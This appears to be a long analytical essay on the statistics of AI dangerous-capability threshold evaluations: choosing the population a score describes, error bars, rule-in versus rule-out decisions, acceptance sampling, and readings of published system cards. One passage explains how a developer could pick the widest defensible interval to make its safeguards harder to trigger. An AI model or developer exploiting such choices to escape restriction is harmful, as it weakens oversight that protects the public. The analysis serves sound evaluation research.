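Somewhere between 100 and 400 tasks, the bank becomes too large for the evaluator to clear the model. The score is eight points below the threshold, so 1.645 standard errors must come to less than 0.08. The variance must therefore be below (0.08/1.645)², or 0.002365. Variation between attempts uses up 0.000212 of this and leaves 0.002153 for the draw of tasks:

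(1 − 60/N) × 0.18/60 < 0.002153

With the same 300 results, an evaluator would clear the model if they drew the 60 tasks from a bank of 212 or fewer (N < 212.5), and restrict it if the bank had 213 or more.

An evaluator who uses the error bar for one population to make a claim about another will be wrong more often than the stated confidence level suggests. Suppose a model's true score on similar tasks is exactly 50%, so the evaluator should restrict it. Under rule-out, an evaluator using the right error bar would clear the model 5% of the time. An evaluator using the error bar for the fixed set would clear it whenever it scored below 47.6%, which would happen about 34% of the time by chance, depending on which tasks the team wrote.

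### When a wider error bar delays safeguards

The superpopulation reading has the wider interval, which makes it the more cautious reading under rule-out and the less cautious one under rule-in.

Suppose a later model scores 58% with the same standard errors. Its lower bound is 55.6% for the fixed set and 51.8% for the bank of 100, so under rule-in the developer would restrict the model in both cases. The lower bound falls to 48.7% for similar tasks and 44.2% for new task families, so in those cases the developer would release the model without extra safeguards, even though it scored eight points above the 50% threshold. The decision again flips from restriction to release when the bank passes 212 tasks.

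If 58% is the later model's true score on similar tasks, rule-in will fail to restrict it 59% of the time with the superpopulation error bar and 16% of the time with the narrower error bar for the fixed set. The narrower error bar is wrong for a claim about new tasks, and using it would also restrict more models whose true scores are below the threshold. But a developer that adopted rule-in and then reported the widest defensible interval would look statistically careful while making its safeguards harder to trigger.

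Rule-in makes sense when someone needs strong evidence before acting against another party. JCGM gives the example of a police radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. In another example, a laboratory screens farm animals for a banned steroid that also occurs naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more. A suspect result leads to a confirmation test, so the first decision is easy to correct.

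The two guarded rules give different answers whenever the interval crosses the threshold. That happens for scores between 47.6% and 52.4% when the population is the fixed set, and between 40.7% and 59.3% when it is similar tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an interval that crosses a threshold as leaving the decision unresolved, but a developer with a release date has to act in the meantime. Under rule-out, the developer keeps the model restricted until more evidence arrives, and under rule-in it releases the model. OpenAI followed the logic of rule-out when it acted on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability.

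### Acceptance sampling: the lot and the process

Manufacturers faced the choice between a bank and a superpopulation long before AI evaluators did. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. An operating characteristic curve shows how likely the buyer is to accept the lot at each level of quality. Kiermeier (2008), in *Visualizing and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans*, calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting an unacceptable one the consumer's risk.

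The curve depends on what the sample represents. *Types of Sampling Plans*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, distinguishes two types. A Type A curve concerns one finite lot, so the chance of acceptance depends on how many defective items that lot contains. A Type B curve concerns a series of lots, or the process that produces them, so the chance of acceptance depends on the process's defect rate. Type A calculations use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and Type B calculations use the binomial.

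An item bank corresponds to a lot, the team's way of writing tasks corresponds to the process, and a task that the model can solve corresponds to a defective item. Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 50 tasks in a bank and never solves the other 45. The evaluator considers such a model dangerous but doesn't know which tasks it can solve. The evaluator draws 20 tasks at random, runs each once, and clears the model if it solves none.

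For the bank, the probability of a false clearance is the probability that all five solvable tasks are among the 30 that the evaluator did not draw:

(30/50) × (29/49) × (28/48) × (27/47) × (26/46) = 6.7%

If a process writes solvable tasks 10% of the time, each of the 20 tasks independently has a 90% chance of being unsolvable, so the probability that all 20 are unsolvable is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. The table gives more points on the two curves.

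| Share of tasks within the model's reach | Chance of clearing, bank of 50 (Type A) | Chance of clearing, process (Type B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| 4% | 35.5% | 44.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The Type B figures are higher because a process with a rate of 10% doesn't put exactly five solvable tasks in every bank of 50. A bank might contain two, in which case the evaluator would clear the model 35.5% of the time, or eight, in which case the evaluator would clear it only about 1% of the time. Averaging over all the banks the process could produce gives 12.2%.

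To get the false-clearance probability below 5%, the evaluator needs 22 tasks for a claim about the bank and 29 for a claim about the process. The gap grows as the evaluator tests more of the bank. After testing all 50 tasks, the evaluator cannot falsely clear the model for the bank, because the tests would have found any solvable task. For the process, a team whose tasks are solvable 10% of the time still has a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of writing 50 that the model cannot solve. If the model fails all 50, the 95% upper bound on the share of solvable tasks is zero for the bank and 5.8% for the process.

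Kiermeier reserves the binomial calculation for a continuous process that is "in-control", meaning that its defect rate is stable. Task writing often isn't stable. A team changes its process when it hires a new specialist or starts discarding tasks that models solve, and the 12.2% then applies only to the old process.

Buyers also use double sampling, which SAS describes as accepting the lot if the first sample contains few enough defective items, rejecting it if there are too many, and taking a second sample if the number falls in between. An evaluator could clear the model after no successes in 20 tasks, restrict it after two or more, and run 20 new tasks after exactly one, clearing the model only if it fails all of the new tasks.

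If a harmless model can solve 1% of the tasks the process produces, the single test of 20 tasks would restrict it 18% of the time and the double test only 5% of the time. But the double test also has a 15.4% chance of clearing a model that can solve 10% of such tasks, compared with 12.2% for the single test. The evaluator has to fix the plan in advance, because adding tasks until the upper bound falls below the threshold will clear dangerous models more often than the stated 5%.

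### The costs of a false clearance and a false alarm

The usual 95% is a convention. With decision theory, one can instead calculate the figure from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A false clearance releases a model whose true score is above the threshold, and a false alarm restricts a model whose true score is below it.

Let q be the probability, given the results, that the true score is above the threshold. Let C be the cost of a false clearance and A the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the model has an expected cost of qC, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Clearing is therefore the cheaper choice if

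q ≤ A/(A + C) = 1/(1 + λ)

where λ = C/A is the cost ratio. If a false clearance is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should accept a probability of up to 1/20, which corresponds to the usual 95% bound.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive this rule for factories deciding whether to approve a production process. They show that the common decision rules all compare the estimate with the threshold plus or minus some number of standard errors, and differ only in that number. The table applies their result to the 60-task evaluation. The last column gives the largest bank for which a score of 42% would clear the model.

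| Cost ratio λ | Highest acceptable q | Margin, in standard errors | Largest bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 (rule-in at 95%) | 95% | −1.645 | No limit |
| 1 (point estimate) | 50% | 0 | No limit |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | No limit |
| 19 (rule-out at 95%) | 5% | 1.645 | 212 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 88 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 70 |

A developer who adopts one of these rules is judging, perhaps without noticing, how bad it is to restrict a harmless model compared with releasing a dangerous one. Using the point estimate means treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Rule-in at 95% is optimal only if restricting a harmless model is 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. That would be hard to defend for a threshold that concerns mass casualties, but easier for one that only starts a further review or blocks uses with many legitimate purposes.

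The same formula can also be applied to an observed score. For the score of 42%, q is about 8% for similar tasks, so clearing the model is the better choice only if a false clearance is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. For new task families, q is 17% and the limit is about 5 times. For a bank of 100, q is 1.7% and the limit is 59 times. For the fixed set, q is roughly 1 in 50 million, so clearing the model is better under almost any weighting of the two errors. But that q is only the probability that the model would average over 50% on those 60 tasks if it kept attempting them, and solving test items does not itself harm anyone.

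These values of q hold if the evaluator considered all true scores about equally likely before the test. Kaur makes the prior belief explicit for red-team tests that find no harmful answers. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is safe, the clean result has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 independent prompts if "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the safe rate is again half that, it takes 9,204. A regulator who starts with odds of ten to one that the model is safe needs only a tenfold reduction, which takes 458 prompts at the 1% rate.

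For the same reason, a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model doesn't mean that 5% of cleared models are dangerous. In an example from JCGM, 10% of the resistors a factory makes are out of specification. With narrow guard bands, inspectors accept 84 of every 100, and about one of those is faulty. A factory with a worse machine would ship more faulty resistors, even with the same instrument and guard bands. Similarly, if models become more capable and most new ones are near or above the threshold, a larger share of the models that pass the same rule will be dangerous.

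This approach has two weaknesses. First, it treats every false clearance as equally bad, whether the model is one point above the threshold or forty. Jiang and Yang accept this simplification because approval decisions usually use a single cut-off, but a developer could instead set a penalty that rises with the true score. The harder problem is that people disagree about the ratio of the harm from a false clearance to the harm from a false rejection. The guide explains the term "consumer's risk" by noting that the consumer often bears the consequences of a false acceptance, while the producer bears those of a false rejection. With an AI model, a delay loses the developer revenue, but much of the harm from a false clearance would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will arrive at a lower ratio, and so a lower confidence level, than the public would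 choose.

### Buying tasks or attempts to settle the decision

More data helps with a decision only if it could change it. For the fixed set, the upper bound is 44.4%, well below the 50% threshold, so the evaluator can stop. For similar tasks, the upper bound is 51.3%, and an evaluator with money left could try to bring it below the threshold by collecting more data.

More attempts at the existing tasks cannot bring the bound below 50%, since even infinitely many would leave it at 51.0%. Adding 22 new tasks with five attempts at each would bring it just below 50% if the score stayed at 42%. But the new tasks will move the score up or down, so the evaluator would have only about an even chance of clearing the model and might prefer to add more than 22. The table gives the fewest additional tasks or attempts that would settle the decision on each reading, again assuming that the score doesn't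 change.

| What the score describes | What would bring the upper bound below 50% |
|---|---|
| The same 60 tasks | Nothing, because it is already below |
| A bank of 400 tasks | 9 more tasks from the bank |
| A superpopulation of similar tasks | 22 more tasks |
| A superpopulation of task families | 24 more families of five tasks |

Running more attempts per task is worthwhile when the claim is about the fixed set of tasks and the score is close to the threshold. If the model had scored 48.5% with the same within-item variance, the upper bound for the fixed set would be 50.9%, and raising the number of attempts per task from 5 to 13 would bring it below 50%. Adding new tasks would not help, because it would change the set the claim describes. An evaluator comparing ways to spend a budget therefore has to keep the population constant. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) does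 this by always targeting the average over the full benchmark, however many items it samples.

Cheng and colleagues study how to allocate attempts across a fixed set of tasks. In their example, an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 programming tasks but can carry out only 1,100 of the 4,400. If the model always gives the same result on each task, one run per task yields the exact score, but the evaluator cannot tell from those runs that it is exact. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random 220 a second time, and count how often the two results disagree. If they rarely disagree, the remaining runs would probably agree too, so the interval around the score can be narrower.

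In 15 of 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower average intervals than choosing the 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Its guarantee is design-based, meaning that it comes from the random choice of runs, and it covers only the 4,400 planned runs. These intervals could therefore settle a decision about that fixed set, but they would be far too narrow for a decision about new tasks.

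*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a method that saves attempts by sampling more where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the attempts across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when a model's success rate approaches zero, because a single rare success can then matter a great deal. An evaluator who needs to make a claim about new tasks could use the resources saved to write some.

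In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Repeating each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first and then for new wordings.

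Sometimes adding tasks or attempts is not the best use of an evaluation budget. Messing also analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether other models' answers are harmful. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. An evaluator can run a small pilot that varies all of these factors to find out which are worth spending more on.

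### One test for every release

Factory inspectors draw a new sample from every lot, so a lucky sample from one lot doesn't affect the result for the next, but AI evaluators often give every new model the same tasks. If the 60 tasks happen to be harder than most tasks of their kind, every current and future model tested on them will score too low.

This shared error largely cancels when an evaluator compares models on the same tasks. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an example with three essay questions and two examiners. The standard error is 0.30 for ranking pupils and 0.35 for judging each mark against a fixed standard. The whole difference comes from the questions' difficulty and the examiners' severity.

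*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows how large a shared error can be. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test for image recognition. When existing models were tested on a new set of images, built from the same source with the same procedure, their accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but their ranking hardly changed. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images and considers it unlikely that developers had adapted their models to the old test.

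The old test would have worked well for choosing the best model, but a model that cleared a fixed accuracy requirement by ten points on that test might have failed the requirement on the new images. A one-point difference between models on the old test also corresponded to a difference of more than one point on the new one.

A dangerous capability threshold is an absolute standard, so the shared error affects every decision. Suppose two successive models both have a true score of exactly 50% on similar tasks, and the evaluator applies rule-out with the right error bar. Each model then has a 5% chance of being falsely cleared. If their results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier comparison, an evaluator who falsely clears one model has a 31% chance of falsely clearing the other on the same tasks. Replacing some or all of the tasks between releases lowers this figure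 but makes comparisons between the models less precise, as the table shows.

| Tasks kept from the previous release | 95% interval for the difference between the models | Chance of a false clearance after an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | ± 9.9 points | 31% |
| 30 | ± 13.1 points | 14% |
| None | ± 15.7 points | 5% |

If a developer reuses the same tasks over many releases, its false clearances cluster, although their expected number doesn't rise. The developer either gets nearly all of its borderline decisions right or gets several in a row wrong. Consistent results are therefore weaker evidence that the test is sound than they would be with new tasks each time. The clustering matters more if each clearance makes the next one easier, for example because staff come to trust the test.

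The task-by-task comparison that Miller recommends can also help with threshold decisions. If a developer knows from other evidence, such as complete simulated attacks, that an earlier model was safe to release, it can measure how much better the new model does on the same tasks. The reference model has to stay the same across releases. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, five successive gains of six points would raise the score by 30 points, even though each gain would be too small to distinguish from zero with an interval of ± 9.9.

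## What do developers' published threshold evaluations estimate?

A developer needs a score, an error bar and a population to apply any of these decision rules. System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, give scores and sometimes error bars. Readers usually have to infer the population from how the developer collected the results.

Anthropic set a mark for each automated biology test in the Claude Opus 5 card. Reaching the mark counts as "notable capability", which is evidence about the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds but doesn't settle whether the model has crossed either one. The table gives four of the results.

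| Test | Result for Opus 5 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.802 and 0.872 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA screening, ten targets | 7 of 10 | All 10, for the lower of two concern levels |
| RNA design, one task | Average above the 75th percentile | 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best of them |

### Two tasks and a mark of 0.80

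Opus 5 passed the mark on both virology tasks, but on one it scored 0.802 against a mark of 0.80. Another round of attempts might put that score below 0.80. If the score on a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the model made ten attempts, the standard error is 0.016, and a model whose true score was exactly 0.80 would get 0.802 or more 45% of the time. With that standard deviation, an evaluator who measured 0.802 would need about 1,700 attempts to show that the true score is above 0.80.

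A claim about similar tasks would rest on only two tasks. Their average score is 0.837, with a standard error of 0.035. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 0.77 to 0.91, but the correction for such a small sample raises the multiplier to 12.7, and the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.28. No score can exceed 1, so the result excludes only averages below 0.39, and a developer could not use it to rule the capability in or out.

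Five more tasks would be enough to raise the one-sided lower bound above 0.80, if results varied as little across all seven tasks as they did across these two and the average stayed the same. But such tasks are expensive, and three outside organisations helped Anthropic develop these two.

In September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the same tasks, according to Anthropic's model card. The close agreement suggests that scores on these tasks are fairly stable, but it gives no information about other tasks, however many models Anthropic tests.

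The wide interval did little harm because Anthropic did not use the scores to clear either model. It applies the CB-1 protections even though it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1. Lower scores on two tasks would hardly have justified removing those protections.

### Seven of ten targets

In the DNA screening test, a model reached the lower concern level only if it succeeded for all ten targets with at least one screening method. Opus 5 succeeded for seven. If the claim is about these ten targets, the only uncertainty is whether the model would succeed for the same ones again. If the ten stand for a wider supply of similar targets, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 35% to 93%. ("Exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve.)

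An "all ten" rule is an unreliable warning of dangerous capability. A model with a true success rate of 95% would fail to meet it 40% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. To meet the rule 95% of the time, a model would need a success rate of 99.5%. The count of seven is more informative than whether the model met the rule, since a model with a 95% success rate would score seven or lower only about 1% of the time.

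The higher concern level in the Opus 5 card required success against all screening methods for at least one target, so a model could reach the higher level without reaching the lower one. By September, Anthropic had reworded the levels to require that a model meet five grading criteria for all ten targets, on at least one method for the lower level and on every method for the higher. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one target. That count may not follow the same rule as the earlier count of seven, so the lower number may not mean that the newer model is weaker.

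Anthropic plans to retire the test. The test's automatic grader may reject some valid answers and accept some that would not work, and the company increasingly doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for real success. The interval of 35% to 93% does not account for either problem, because it is calculated as if every grade were correct.

### Eight attempts against 57 people

Opus 5 made eight attempts at the RNA design task. These attempts support a comparison between the model and the human participants on this task. They don't provide an interval for performance on similar tasks, because the variance between tasks can't be estimated from a single task.

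The human baseline is also uncertain. If the 57 participants are a random sample of such specialists, the 95% interval for the specialists' true 75th percentile runs from about the 36th-lowest score in the sample to the 50th-lowest. A model that scores just above the sample's 75th percentile might therefore score below the true one. The best participant's score is an even less stable standard, because a second group of 57 from the same pool would have a 50% chance of including someone who scores higher.

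One of Opus 5's eight attempts beat the top human participant on one measure, predicting the properties of the best sequences. That would be only mildly surprising even if the model were no better than the participants. If all 65 results came from the same distribution, one of the model's eight would be the highest 12% of the time (8/65).

The comparison also depends on time limits. Participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the model had two hours of computing time and up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Similar limits make the comparison fair, but the well-resourced team in the threat model would not have to stop after two hours. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model to learn from, and Opus 5 scored slightly below Claude Mythos 5 on all but one measure. No human participants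 took this version, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

Anthropic has a good reason to rely on this one task, because few tests offer both unpublished data and 57 human results. The company describes the test as only an early indicator. That description fits the evidence, which supports a claim about one skill on one problem.

### The highest score across snapshots

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, at several points in training. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 5, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling".

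The highest of several snapshots' scores is, on average, higher than any one snapshot's true score. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable, and each one's score has the standard error of 0.016 from the virology example. The highest of the five scores will on average be 0.018 above the true score. A reported 0.802 would then be typical of snapshots with a true score of 0.784, which is below the mark.

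Taking the highest score across a model's snapshots makes the model look stronger, which is a cautious bias when a developer wants to rule a capability out. It also prevents a snapshot that scores badly only because it refuses to answer from lowering the result. But it complicates comparisons between models, since a model with more snapshots has more chances of a high score. The highest scores on different tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case no single snapshot achieved the full set of results.

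Anthropic's figure is the highest of several snapshots' average scores. An attacker has access to one released version and can keep the best of many attempts, so the figure also does not estimate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

Anthropic did not apply the same caution when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on the protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered its designs in its only run, and an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. The early snapshot could also have been weaker than the released Opus 5. Anthropic had other reasons for its judgment, including that Opus 5 failed by repeatedly getting stuck checking its own work. That is more informative than the count of successes, but it still comes from two runs.

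### Software, refusals and scoring rules

Some evaluation choices change a score more than the sampling of tasks does. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic updated the software for the virology questions with images. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1. All four scores are far above the experts' 0.221, so no plausible choice of population would change whether a model passes that mark on this test.

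How refusals were counted mattered more on OpenAI's 60-question biology test. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%. If the questions are a sample of similar ones, the one-sided upper bound on the lower score is 73% and the one-sided lower bound on the higher score is 82%. Each bound is on the same side of the threshold as its score, so whether Astra exceeds the threshold depends on how OpenAI counts refusals, not on sampling error.

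A developer can also calculate several scores from the same runs. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 browser flaws, Anthropic counted how many of 16 steps towards a working attack a model completed. It reported the average number of steps per attempt, the share of steps reached within three attempts, and the number of complete attacks. The first two scores come from runs in which the software told the model to continue if it stopped early. The number of complete attacks also includes runs without that prompt.

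| Model | Average steps | Share reached in three attempts | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 78% | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 70% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 40% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 31% | 0 |

Opus 5 completed less than twice as many steps on average as Opus 4.8, but about fifty times as many full attacks. It was 6% behind Mythos 5 on average steps and 25% behind on full attacks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, which agrees better with the count of full attacks. That count is also a closer measure of the threat, because an attacker gains little from completing only the early steps.

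### An error bar from subsamples

Anthropic publishes intervals for its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses the index to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. Opus 5's value is 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks.

To calculate the interval, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. If it drew each subsample without replacement, the finite population correction applies. For a plain average over N benchmarks, the variance between such subsamples is

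(1 − 0.8) × B/(0.8N) = 0.25 × B/N

The variance for a claim about similar benchmarks is B/N, four times the variance behind the published interval, so the standard error is twice as large. Doubling the distance from 162.1 to each end of the published interval gives an interval from about 154 to 172.5. The factor of two is approximate because the index comes from a statistical model rather than a plain average. The published interval mainly shows how much the index depends on which of the existing benchmarks Anthropic includes.

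Anthropic describes Opus 5 as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5, which has a value of 161.3, and a wider interval would not change that. A wider interval would matter more for judging whether progress is speeding up, because the data would then be compatible with a larger acceleration. It is hard to say how much larger, since models that share benchmarks share some of the error.

### Tests that cannot set an upper limit

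If a model failed a set of automated research tasks, Anthropic used to be confident that the model lacked skills needed to speed up AI research substantially. Opus 5 exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic therefore stopped counting the set as evidence that the model is below the company's risk threshold, and it did not run the tasks for Mythos 5.1.

That inference was right, because a rule-out test can show that a model is unable to do a researcher's job only if the model fails the test. Passing does not prove that the model can do the job, so a model that passes may or may not be able to do it.

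In June, METR (2026) had the same difficulty with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR reported that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks and would need more hard ones that were ready to run.

Even if a model failed all 38 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar tasks would be 7.6%. Mythos 5 did much better than that, so METR had to rely on other evidence. It saw the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more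 information from Anthropic.

METR's earlier time horizon estimates provided a usable upper limit. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the upper end was under six hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wider interval to a nearly saturated test with few very long tasks. She did not take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally.

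Extending the curve to longer tasks would require knowing how difficulty grows with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase in length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecast for tasks that take weeks depends on the curve's shape at lengths for which there is no data.

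METR's later assessments of Anthropic's models relied less on its own tasks:

- **Mythos 5.1:** METR (2026) based its September assessment mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It added a few tests of its own.
- **Opus 5.5:** METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days, and did not aim to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.
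- **Mythos 5.2:** METR (2026) judged in September, in a summary published in November, that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was one task, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, together with information from Anthropic.

The 212 benchmarks are a broad collection, but they are not a sample of an AI laboratory's work. The questionnaire and interview concern that work directly, though the answers come from the developer whose model METR was assessing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's three summaries before METR approved the final text. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR describes AI research capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

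### A handful of experts

As automated tests lose their value, judgments about the CB-2 threshold depend more on people's assessments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to work with the model and rate how much it helped from 0 to 4. Level 3 corresponds to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and level 4 to rare insights from a world-leading expert.

Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third expert rated it 0. If the first two both rated it 3, the three ratings average 2, and the 95% interval extends beyond both ends of the scale. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

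Anthropic notes that no expert it has worked with has yet rated a model at level 4. This is close to what CB-2 is about, but a small panel can't rule out that many similar experts would give a 4. If three experts all give ratings below 4, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would give a 4 is 63%. With ten experts, it is 26%. Both figures assume that the panel is a random sample of experts, which it is not.

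In another exercise, five biologists each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

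Five teams are too few to support that conclusion statistically. Only ten different pairs of teams could take the top two places, so even if both specialist teams had outscored all three generalist teams, there would have been a 10% chance of that result by luck. The exercise could hardly have shown a significant difference, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the groups perform equally well. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97% for similar participants. That figure measures their opinion, because no team worked without the model.

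Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because reviewers described four weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misreadings of published findings, and plans that ignored practical limits. These observations are more relevant to the threat than a score on RNA sequences because they come from people attempting long, open-ended work. They are also more convincing than any one panel's ratings because similar weaknesses appeared in several exercises and in Mythos 5.

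The model could still be more capable than this evidence suggests. Reviewers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in it than in the final model. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompts and software reduced the problems somewhat, though the shortage of ideas persisted. An attacker unusually skilled with language models might get more from Mythos 5.1 than a typical reviewer did, so typical reviewers are not the right population for a worst-case claim.

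The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 in November used the same approach with larger groups. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the model's system card. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

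Mowshowitz, who regularly writes about system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but doubted that this method would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. He also objected that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the decision. That objection is fair, because if 3 out of 10 is reassuring, readers need to know whether 5 would have been.

### How much the scores decide

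The scores had a limited role in each of these decisions. Opus 5 passed the marks on both virology tasks, but Anthropic was already treating its models as CB-1. Opus 5 also passed the first mark on the RNA task, which concerns CB-2, but Anthropic still placed it below that threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasoned that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Comparing each model with a recent one is efficient, but modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one.

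For the AI research threshold, the most important evidence was the experience of Anthropic's own staff, who used Opus 5 extensively before its release and found that it was not close to replacing them. They used it for the work that the threshold concerns, which no task suite can fully reproduce. But they did not select that work at random or grade it with a rubric, so nobody can calculate an error bar for their conclusion.

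The other part of that threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1, the test was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. If the limit is 2, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 passes under the point-estimate rule but fails under rule-out, so both sides could accept METR's figures and still disagree about the decision.

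Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, puts less weight on individual tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The change has a sound statistical justification, because two virology tasks or one RNA task cannot support a decision about a whole category of weapons. But nobody can calculate how often an overall judgment will be wrong, and outsiders can't check whether a given result would have changed it.

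Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also revises the thresholds themselves, for AI research and novel weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, an earlier commentary, Mowshowitz argued that the new CB-2 wording is strictly harder for a model to meet, because the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists, and removing other barriers doesn't count. In terms of a weighted score, the revision puts most of the weight on one kind of task. If he is right that other barriers matter, a test that represents the written threshold well could still represent the threat badly.

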